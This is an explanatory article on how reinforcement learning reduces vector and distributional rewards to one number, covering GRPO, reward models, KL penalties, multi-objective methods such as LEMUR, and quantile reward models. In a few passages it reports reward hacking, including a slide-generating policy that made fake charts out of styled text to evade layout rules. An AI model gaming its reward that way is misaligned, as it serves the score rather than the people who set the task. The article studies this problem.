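# Vector and distributional rewards in reinforcement learning, and their reduction to a single number

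## How reinforcement learning uses a reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system to make decisions. The system acts, receives a score for what it did, and changes so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used it on board games, video games and robots, and it is now a standard last stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots. In nearly all of this work the score is one real number, a *scalar reward*, which often leaves out part of the judgement behind it. A chatbot's answer can be accurate but also rude and too long, and a *vector reward* records a separate score for each quality. Graders may also disagree about an answer or be unsure, and a *reward distribution* records the spread of possible scores instead of a single value. The training algorithm still has to use either kind of reward to update the parameters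 of one neural network, and how much of the extra information affects the update depends on the algorithm.

### Policies, episodes and returns

The rule that picks the actions is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$: the probability of action $a$ in situation, or *state*, $s$. It is usually a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, which can number in the billions. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, with a reward $r_t$ after each action. The record of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*, $\tau$, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards,

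$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Both the policy and its surroundings may involve chance, so returns vary from episode to episode. The usual objective is the *expected return*, an average over trajectories weighted by their probability under the policy:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

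This average already discards information about how returns vary between episodes. A policy that earns 5 in every episode has the same $J$ as one that earns 0 in half of its episodes and 10 in the other half.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models fit the scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the environment only appends that token to the text. Episodes always end, so $\gamma$ can be 1. In the simplest case, the only reward comes at the end, for the whole response. The return of an episode is then $r(x,y)$, the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$.

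### The reward as a multiplier

To improve the policy, training needs the gradient of $J$, the vector $\nabla_\theta J$ that points in the direction in parameter space where $J$ rises fastest. The parameters affect $J$ only through the probabilities of trajectories, so

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau).$$

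The second step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. Its purpose is practical: the right-hand side is an average over the policy's own behaviour, which anyone can estimate by running the policy a few times. The logarithm of $p_\theta(\tau)$ splits into a term for the starting state, terms for the environment's transitions and terms for the policy's choices. Only the last of these depend on $\theta$, which leaves

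$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The *policy gradient* uses the reward once, as a number that multiplies a vector. The vector points towards parameters that make the sampled actions more probable. The return scales the update, and a negative return reverses its direction. The calculation doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from a person, a program that runs unit tests, or another neural network.

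Other algorithms follow the same pattern. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, writes six common training methods in the same form, each with its own "gradient coefficient" in front of $\nabla\log\pi$. The coefficient is 1 for plain imitation of good examples and depends on the reward in the reinforcement learning methods. Anything a grader noticed about a response, such as that it was accurate, rude or too long, can affect the network only through that coefficient.

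### Baselines, advantages and GRPO

The raw estimate is noisy. If every return lies between 90 and 100, every sampled action gets a strong push upwards, and the useful information sits in the small differences between pushes. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b(s)$, any quantity that does not depend on the action. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives the short proof that this is harmless. The expected contribution of the baseline is

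$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0 ,$$

so the average gradient stays the same, and a well-chosen baseline makes it less noisy. The same argument allows training to ignore any reward that came before the action in question.

A common baseline is $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The difference, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average from that state. The advantage averages zero over actions drawn from the policy.

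Estimating $V$ usually takes a second network, the *critic*. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the default method for language models, trains one alongside the policy, and it is typically about as large as the policy itself. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without it. GRPO samples $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores each, and uses the group as its own yardstick:

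$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Every token of response $i$ then receives the advantage $\hat A_i$. The original experiments used 64 responses per question, but four are enough to show the behaviour.

| Rewards of four responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
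| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 4.33 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(The standard deviation here divides by $G$. Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so the last row does not divide by zero.)

A correct answer gets three times as much credit when it is the only correct one in its group as when two others are also correct. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change this credit. A group whose rewards are all equal produces no learning signal, which *RePO* (2025) describes as a frequent problem on tasks that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.

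The proof about baselines applies much better to the subtraction in GRPO's formula than to the division. For a right-or-wrong reward with success rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by it gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. According to Shen and colleagues, this division distinguishes GRPO from other critic-free methods and causes its statistical biases. When a language model is trained on several rewards at once, the normalisation can also erase distinctions between responses.

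### Where the number comes from

Some tasks come with a checker. A mathematical answer matches the known solution or fails to, and code passes its tests or does not. For qualities such as helpfulness no checker exists, and developers train a *reward model* to predict what people prefer. People are better at comparing than at grading, so the data consist of pairs: for prompt $x$, a person picks the better of two responses. The *Bradley-Terry model*, from 1952, links such choices to hidden scores:

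$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of either choice, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over pairs with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$.

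*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual reward model as a language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single scalar. The architecture therefore reduces the reward to one number before any training of the policy begins. Adding the same amount $f(x)$ to the scores of all responses to a prompt $x$ leaves every predicted choice between them unchanged, so a score of 7 on one prompt is not comparable to a score of 7 on another. This does not affect GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes $f(x)$.

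A reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. A policy that chases its scores without restraint can drift to strange responses that score well for no good reason. The standard protection is a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. For each prompt, the *KL-regularised objective* is

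$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the objective has the same form for learned preferences and for checkable answers, and only the source of $r$ differs. This objective already combines two aims, a high score and closeness to the reference, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight.

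The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that it needs nothing beyond the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Solve the formula for the reward, $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and put that into the objective. It becomes

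$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The policy appears only in the second term, which reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A probability 0.8 and response B probability 0.2, with rewards 0 and 1. The optimal policy raises B's probability to 0.40 at $\beta=1$ and to 0.93 at $\beta=0.25$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can produce. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. Dymetman traces the result to control theory in the 2000s and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

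Real training only approximates this optimum. PPO and GRPO maximize surrogate objectives, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reports that many implementations of GRPO set $\beta=0$, which removes the penalty. The formula is still the clearest description of how a reward changes a policy. The reward multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends on a single number.

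### Several objectives, one set of parameters

Now let the reward have $m$ components, say one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Each has its own expected return, $J_1,\dots,J_m$, and each return has its own gradient. The derivative is therefore a matrix, the *Jacobian* $\mathcal{J}$, with a row for every objective and a column for every parameter. A small step $d$ in parameter space changes all the objectives at once, by approximately

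$$\mathbf{J}(\theta+d)-\mathbf{J}(\theta)\approx\mathcal{J}d .$$

Nobody can apply one step to helpfulness and a different one to harmlessness, because the same parameters produce both.

In a toy policy with two parameters, $J_1$ has gradient $(1,0)$ and $J_2$ has gradient $(-0.5,1)$. These gradients *conflict*, which *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) defines as having a negative inner product. Here are three steps of equal length.

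| Step | Change in $J_1$ | Change in $J_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0) | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| (0.08, 0.06) | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| (0.06, 0.08) | +0.06 | +0.05 |

Following $J_1$ alone makes $J_2$ worse. The other two steps in the table improve both objectives, so both can improve even when they conflict. But one of these steps improves $J_1$ more and the other improves $J_2$ more, so the table doesn't determine which is better. With a scalar objective, the better of two steps is the one with the larger gain.

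Without a further rule, reward vectors can be compared only by *Pareto dominance*. One vector dominates another if it is at least as good in every component and strictly better in at least one. Suppose three policies have expected returns (helpfulness, harmlessness) of A = (8, 3), B = (4, 7) and C = (3, 6). B dominates C because it is better in both components. A does not dominate C because it is less harmless, and neither A nor B dominates the other. The vectors that no other vector dominates form the *Pareto front*, here A and B, and a policy on the front is *Pareto-optimal*. *Divide and Conquer* (2024), a paper on finding such fronts, connects the idea to decision-makers whose satisfaction rises with every component. Such decision-makers can discard C, but to choose between A and B they must decide how much harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth.

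Gradient methods do not guarantee a solution on the Pareto front. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* that these methods generally converge to a *Pareto stationary* point, where some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. Every Pareto-optimal point of a smooth, unconstrained problem is Pareto stationary, but so are some points that are not Pareto-optimal.

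### A scalar goal and a single direction

Discussions of reward often merge a claim about goals with a claim about updates. The first is that anything we want from a system can be expressed as one number to maximise. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, called this the reward hypothesis, and Murphy comments that whether it is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". The axioms under which it holds need separate discussion. The second claim is arithmetic. Whatever form the goal takes, an update replaces $\theta$ with $\theta+\eta d$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $d$ is a single vector.

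The arithmetic does not support the claim about goals. Quinton and Rey, for example, describe an algorithm that has no explicit scalar objective. It computes all $m$ gradients, which form the rows of the Jacobian, passes this matrix through an *aggregator* (any function that turns the matrix into one vector), and steps along the result. Ordinary gradient descent is the special case with one row. They prove that their own aggregator leads to the Pareto front if the objectives are smooth and convex and some further conditions hold. Neural network objectives are not convex, and even in the convex case the theorem does not specify which point on the front the algorithm reaches. The algorithm still makes a trade-off between the objectives, even though no one has stated what it should be.

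Suppose instead that someone does state one, as a smooth *utility function* $u(J_1,\dots,J_m)$. By the chain rule the gradient of $u$ is $\mathcal{J}^\top w$, where the weights $w$ are the slopes of $u$ at the current point. Quinton and Rey's aggregator also produces a vector of the form $\mathcal{J}^\top w$, with weights that it recomputes from the gradients at each step. The policy gradient then gives these weights a simple meaning. Row $k$ of the Jacobian is the average of $A_k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $A_k$ is the advantage on objective $k$, so

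$$\mathcal{J}^\top w=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_k w_k A_k(y)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

For any one response, the gradients of all the objectives lie along the same line, so weighting the gradients is equivalent to weighting the advantages. Each response still gets one coefficient, even when the objectives have no fixed exchange rate and the weights change from one update to the next.

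## Rewards with several components

The usual formal model of a reinforcement learning task is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function. A *multi-objective Markov decision process* changes only the reward function, which returns a vector $\mathbf r(s,a)\in\mathbb R^d$ with one component for each of $d$ objectives. Each component has its own expected return, and ordinary reinforcement learning is the case $d=1$. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023), a reply to David Silver and colleagues, argues that scalar methods are therefore the special case, because an algorithm built for vector rewards can also handle scalar ones, but not vice versa.

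Suppose a delivery robot earns one reward for progress and another for safety, over three steps without discounting.

| Step | Progress | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Return | 8 | −2 |

In a table of rewards with a row for each time step and a column for each quantity, adding down a column gives the total of one quantity over time, while adding across a row requires deciding how much progress a unit of danger is worth. A long list of rewards is therefore not necessarily a vector reward. For example, *process reward models*, which Shen and colleagues describe as labelling the intermediate steps of a solution, give one response many numbers, but these all belong in a single column.

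### What the components stand for

A reward most clearly has several components when the task has separate aims. In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026), a simulated car learns Berlin's Formula E circuit from rewards for high speed, keeping to the track and completing laps, and a penalty for low speed. Cornering faster raises the risk of leaving the track, and no measurement can determine how much risk a faster lap justifies. The designers made this value judgement when they weighted the high-speed reward at 0.6 and the track reward at 0.2.

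Test results for code can be added up without judging how much each test matters if all the tests check one specification, because the sum then measures progress towards one aim. A program that faces ten tests earns ten results, each 0 or 1. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a paper on training a very large language model, uses the share of tests passed as the reward, so seven passes earn 0.7. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an all-or-nothing reward, under which seven passes earn 0. Partial credit gives a denser signal, but under both rules the programs that pass every test earn the highest reward. If the suite also scored memory use and running time, someone would have to decide how much each matters. The separate results can be useful even for a single aim, and a 2026 method called Vector Policy Optimization uses them to train for varied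 solutions.

Rubrics lie somewhere between these cases. A rubric splits the quality of a response into explicit criteria, which a language model acting as judge can assess one at a time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual conversion to a scalar. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, positive for a desired property and negative for an undesired one, and $g_k$ is 1 if the response has the property and 0 if it doesn't:

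$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A rubric for a medical question might have three criteria: the response names the likely cause (weight 5), tells the patient when to see a doctor (3), and invents a statistic (−2). A response that names the cause, omits the advice and invents a statistic scores 5/10. A response that misses the cause, gives the advice and invents nothing also scores 5/10. Training treats the two as equally good, although a doctor probably wouldn't. The criteria and their number also change with the prompt, so the third component for one question may be unrelated to the third component for the next.

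The components of a reward can also represent different people, with each person's preferences as an independent objective. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list this among the possible designs for advanced AI in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. A trade-off between such components is a judgement about how much each person's preferences should count.

Several judges may, however, all be scoring the same objective. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has multiple strong language models score each response against the same rubric, and keeps the median score for each criterion. These medians form a vector with one component per criterion, but the models' scores for any one criterion are treated as noisy estimates of one quantity, and the median is meant to remove errors. Ensembles of reward models usually rely on the same assumption. If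 the judges disagree because their scores reflect different preferences, the median is a compromise between those preferences, and calling it noise reduction is misleading.

A reader of the essay by Smith and colleagues asked whether multi-objective learning is just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective, $S(V)$, where $V$ is the vector and $S$ the function that combines its components. This is largely true of the racing car, because once the weights are set and the algorithm receives only the sum, the components are features of a scalar reward. The same reader noted that people can inspect the vector and change $S$ while the system is running, neither of which a single objective allows. Both require the system to keep the components separate after the designers have specified them.

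### How designers obtain the components

The oldest method is to write each component by hand. Vamplew and colleagues contend that this is typically easier than designing one scalar that captures every factor of interest. That seems right about the combination, but each component can still be wrong. *CogEvol* (2026), a system that generates teaching materials, scores slides with $0.6$ times a vision-language model's mark plus $0.4$ times a rule-based mark for layout. The rules went through five versions, each fixing something the policy had learned to exploit. At one point the model began making fake charts out of styled text, which got around the rules about charts.

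Verifiers, which are hand-written components that compare an answer with a known solution, have to fit the task. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on models that handle images and text, points out that "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a mathematics problem but different when the task is to transcribe text from an image.

A judge model can score several qualities that rules can't capture at once. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to predict how a software environment will respond to an action, a judge marks each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. The mean mark is multiplied by 5 to give a score between 5 and 25. For some tasks, a program also checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* combines the judge's score with the program's in a 9 to 1 ratio. If that is a weighted average, passing the check adds 2.5 points, as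 much as raising the judge's mean mark by about 0.56.

### LEMUR: components learned from preferences

The remaining option is to learn the components from people's choices. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots, using several *teachers* with different preferences. The environment has a true reward vector $\mathbf r$ that the learner never sees. Teacher $j$ judges behaviour by the utility $u_j=\omega_j^\top\mathbf r$, where $\omega_j$ is that teacher's vector of weights. In the running task MO-Cheetah, teacher A gives speed a weight of 0.6 and energy saving a weight of 0.4, and teacher B reverses these weights.

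Training begins with exploration without a task reward, to collect varied behaviour. Each teacher then compares pairs of 50-step clips, and LEMUR fits a separate reward model to each teacher's choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. Each model outputs a vector, but a comparison reveals only which clip has the larger weighted sum of components. LEMUR therefore varies the weights slightly between comparisons, so that the answers constrain more than one combination of the components. This assumes that the learner knows the weights behind each answer. A variant with a set of scalar reward models for each teacher doesn't need that assumption. It still learned a compromise, but with somewhat lower returns.

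The learned utilities form a new vector with one component per teacher. LEMUR trains six policies on this vector, each with its own weights over the teachers, and all six learn from a shared store of past experience. Whenever the reward models change, LEMUR recalculates the stored rewards. Each teacher can then choose from the resulting policies.

Most of the experiments used scripted teachers on four simulated tasks. Two baselines reduced the feedback to a scalar early: one pooled all the answers into a single reward model, and the other trained one policy on the average of the teachers' learned rewards. Both made almost no progress. Adikari and colleagues take this as evidence that merging conflicting rewards harms learning, but the evaluation favoured LEMUR. For each teacher, it compared the best recent episode from any of LEMUR's six policies with the best from a baseline's only policy.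 LEMUR's policies also maximise weighted sums of the learned rewards, some presumably with nearly equal weights, so averaging alone can't explain why the second baseline failed. Removing the shared store of experience reduced LEMUR's performance more than any other removal they tried, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from training policies together.

PbMORL, an earlier method that also keeps six policies but pools the teachers' answers, is a fairer comparison. The two can be compared by *hypervolume*, a standard measure of the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies dominates. On the one-legged robot MO-Hopper, LEMUR's hypervolume was 3.67 million and PbMORL's was 2.27 million. On the other three tasks the two were within one standard deviation, and PbMORL had the higher mean on two of them. On MO-Cheetah, LEMUR's best compromise served the worse-off teacher better,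 scoring 4,886 against PbMORL's 3,313 on a welfare measure that gives that teacher extra weight.

The results against an *oracle*, the same algorithm trained on the true utilities, are better evidence that the reward models work. LEMUR kept over 90% of the oracle's normalised return on MO-Cheetah, even with profiles as far apart as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). On MO-Hopper it reached 81–87% at the standard level of conflict and 86–97% at a harder one. In a small test with human feedback, the authors acted as the teachers, and each answered 200 questions in under half an hour. This shows that the method can run on human answers, but not whether it works with answers from people who didn't design it.

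### Mixed rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models rarely use the term "vector reward", but their systems combine many signals. Some use different signals for different tasks. Alibaba trained its reasoning model QwQ-32B with a general reward model and rule-based verifiers. According to VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source model QwQ-32B matches DeepSeek-R1*, the first phase used an answer checker for mathematics and a server that ran code, and a second phase introduced the general reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses verifiers for checkable tasks. For other tasks, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference and estimates the probability that the response is better. *AgentOmnia* (2026) routes each trajectory to rules, a rubric or both, and converts the results to 0 or 1.

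In systems like these, one response may receive only one score. The policy still has several objectives because all the tasks train the same parameters, and each task's proportion of the training data acts as its weight. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a roughly balanced mixture of mathematics, science, code and tool use for its reasoning stage. Shen and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5V report's observation that a weak reward for one capability can disrupt training across domains.

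Length terms mix objectives within a single response. The Kimi k1.5 developers saw responses grow much longer during training, which improved performance but raised costs. For a group of responses to one problem, they calculated

$$\lambda_i=0.5-\frac{\text{len}_i-\text{len}_{\min}}{\text{len}_{\max}-\text{len}_{\min}},$$

and gave a correct response $\lambda_i$ and an incorrect one $\min(0,\lambda_i)$. If all the lengths are equal, the term is zero.

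| Length in tokens | Length reward if correct | Length reward if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (shortest) | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 (longest) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The training reward is the 0-or-1 reward for correctness plus this term multiplied by a weight $c$. The longest correct response then receives $1-0.5c$ and a short incorrect one receives 0, so correct responses always rank above incorrect ones as long as $c$ is below 2. The penalty could slow early training, so the developers switched it on only later.

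A year later, the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explained that models trained under rigid length budgets often failed to make use of extra tokens. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between two rewards. In one phase, a correct response that exceeds its length budget gets no reward, but only on problems where the model's average accuracy has reached a threshold. In the other phase, length doesn't affect the reward. On an earlier Kimi model, Toggle cut output length by 25–30% with a negligible effect on performance. The report describes this as alternating optimisation of a two-objective problem, though the reward at any given step is still a scalar.

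The GLM-5 paper names three dimensions for general conversation: basic correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality. The reward blends three sources because each has a different weakness. Rules are precise but cover little. Reward models that output a score directly give steady signals, but a policy can exploit them more easily. Judge models that generate an evaluation are harder to exploit but noisier. The blend therefore combines measurements of different qualities with multiple imperfect measurements of the same quality.

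### When components rise and fall together

A reward vector with correlated components carries less information than the number of components suggests. For two rewards with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the correlation between either reward and their average is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. At $\rho=0.9$ this is 0.97, so the average ranks responses almost exactly as either reward alone does, and the choice of weights hardly matters. The correlation falls to 0.71 at $\rho=0$ and 0.32 at $\rho=-0.8$.

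For example, in a side experiment on MO-Cheetah, Adikari and colleagues trained one policy for each of LEMUR's two supposedly conflicting teachers, then interpolated between the policies' parameters. The resulting policies were poor compromises, but both teachers agreed on which were worst.

| Share of teacher B's policy | Return for A | Return for B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 | 1.57 |
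| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 | 1.65 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 | 1.64 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 | 1.57 |

Solving for the hidden components in the first row gives about 4,025 for speed and −208 for energy, before the teachers' weights. Teacher B gives energy the larger weight, but the speed component is so much larger that it dominates B's return too. So for these five policies, the two returns carry little more information than one. The experiments with profiles of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are therefore a harder test of LEMUR than the standard setting.

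Correlation between criteria can also distort the reward from a rubric. If four criteria have equal weight, and three measure thoroughness while one measures accuracy, thoroughness gets three quarters of the total weight, even if no one intended that.

Two reward components can be highly correlated and still conflict, because the correlation depends on which policies or responses are sampled. Among policies that range from incompetent to good, nearly all measures of quality improve together. But on a Pareto front with two objectives, any move along the front that raises one component lowers the other, by definition. Two rewards can therefore look interchangeable early in training and then conflict once the policy has made the improvements that serve both.

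## Rewards given as probability distributions

A *reward distribution* gives the probability $p(r\mid x,y)$ of each score $r$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, instead of a single number $r(x,y)$. Unlike a vector reward, it usually concerns one overall quality of the response.

Suppose every rater gives response A a 0.5, while half give response B a 0 and half give it a 1. Both responses have a mean of 0.5, so a reward model that predicts the average rating scores them equally, even though the standard deviation is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. Whether this difference should affect training depends on why B's ratings vary.

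### What the spread can mean

Divided raters are only one reason why a response might have an even chance of scoring 0 or 1.

| Source of the spread | How B could come to have it | What more data would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the outcome | B is a program that uses random numbers and passes its test on half of all runs | Measure the 50% more precisely, without reducing the spread |
| The reward model's ignorance | B has one correct score, but the training data leave open whether it is 0 or 1 | Shrink the spread towards zero |
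| Disagreement among people | Half of the raters like what B does and half object to it | Measure the split more precisely; only information about who is rating would reduce the spread |
| Returns under a policy | B is the first move of an episode, and the policy's later moves succeed half of the time | Measure the present spread more precisely, until further training changes the policy |

Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if more data would remove it and *aleatoric* if not. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives the standard way to divide the variance of an outcome $Y$ between them:

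$$\operatorname{Var}[Y]=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb E[Y\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta\big(\operatorname{Var}[Y\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

Here $\theta$ ranges over the models that remain plausible given the data. For response B the total is 0.25. If B is the unreliable program, every plausible model predicts a 50% pass rate, and the whole 0.25 is aleatoric. If B's true score is either 0 or 1 and the data don't settle which, half of the plausible models predict 0, half predict 1, and the whole 0.25 is epistemic. The total alone can't distinguish the two cases. Disagreement among people counts as aleatoric for a model that receives only the prompt and the response, but most of it becomes predictable if the model also receives the rater's identity.

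### Fitting a distribution to ratings

The most direct method is to collect many people's ratings of one response and train a model to predict the proportion who give each rating. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described such a model, DPRM, in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*. Each rater places a response in one of six categories, and each category has a fixed reward.

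| | Helpful | Neutral | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Harmful | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories, ignores how far apart the categories are. Suppose 90% of raters call a response helpful and harmless, and 10% call it neutral and harmless. A model that gets the 90% right but puts the other 10% in "not helpful, harmless" has the same cross-entropy as one that puts it in "not helpful, harmful". DPRM uses *optimal transport* instead. It considers the ways of moving probability between categories to make the prediction match the target. Each move is weighted by the difference between the two categories' rewards, and the loss is the smallest possible total. The two errors then give losses of $0.1\times1.5=0.15$ and $0.1\times3.5=0.35$. A flaw in this weighting is that confusing "not helpful, harmless" with "helpful, harmful"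 adds nothing to the loss, because both have a reward of −1.

DPRM uses only the mean of its distribution as the reward for reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues had no data from a real crowd, so they asked a commercial language model to play people with different backgrounds. In one evaluation, human judges picked the best response from five versions of a Llama 2 model. The version trained with DPRM won 29.7% of the time, against 17.0% for one trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model and 13.6% for one without reinforcement learning. When DPRM was trained with cross-entropy instead, its version won only 17.8% of the time, so the choice of loss seems to have mattered more than predicting a distribution.

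Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, used a method that doesn't need fixed categories. The $\tau$-quantile of a distribution is the value with a share $\tau$ of the probability below it, so the 0.5-quantile is the median. *Quantile regression* learns it by penalising errors in the two directions differently. For a rating $v$ and a prediction $q$, the loss is

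$$\ell_\tau(v,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(v-q) & \text{if } v\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-v) & \text{if } v<q.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.25$, a prediction that is too high costs three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. For response B, the average loss of a prediction between 0 and 1 is

$$\tfrac12\,\tau(1-q)+\tfrac12\,(1-\tau)q=\tfrac12\big(\tau+(1-2\tau)q\big).$$

This is lowest at $q=0$ when $\tau$ is below one half, and at $q=1$ when $\tau$ is above it. A model that fits several quantiles can therefore predict both groups' ratings, whereas one that minimises squared error predicts 0.5.

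Dorka's *Quantile Reward Models* (QRM) are trained in two stages on top of a frozen language model with 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, linear layers learn 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and code readability. In the second, a small *gating network* looks at the prompt and gives each attribute $m$ a weight $g_m$, with the weights summing to 1. QRM then combines the attributes one quantile at a time:

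$$Q(\tau)=\sum_m g_m\,Q_m(\tau).$$

Averaging quantiles doesn't produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls the result one. Suppose one attribute is certain to score 0, another is certain to score 1, and the two have equal weight. A mixture would put half of the probability at 0 and half at 1, like response B, whereas the formula puts all of it at 0.5, like response A. Both have a mean of 0.5, so a test that uses only the mean can't detect the difference.

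RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. QRM scored 91.2 and a Bradley-Terry model built on the same base scored 83.6, but QRM also had access to the attribute ratings. ArmoRM is a closer comparison because it uses the same base size and attributes but predicts one number for each attribute. It scored 90.8, so predicting quantiles added at most 0.4 points. Dorka suggests that QRM handles conflicting annotations better, but argues that its main advantage is in later uses of the distribution, such as training a policy to avoid very low scores.

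The source of QRM's spread is less clear. Dorka describes the spread as aleatoric, but leaves to future work training on conflicting labels that several raters gave the same response. Much of the spread must therefore come from different responses to which the frozen model gives similar features. Some of it may reflect the frozen model's failure to separate good responses from bad ones, which a better model would correct.

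### Score distributions for images

Ratings of images vary widely, but collecting many ratings for each image is expensive. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a distributional reward model on data that usually contain one rating per image for each of four qualities: match to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Ratings run from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

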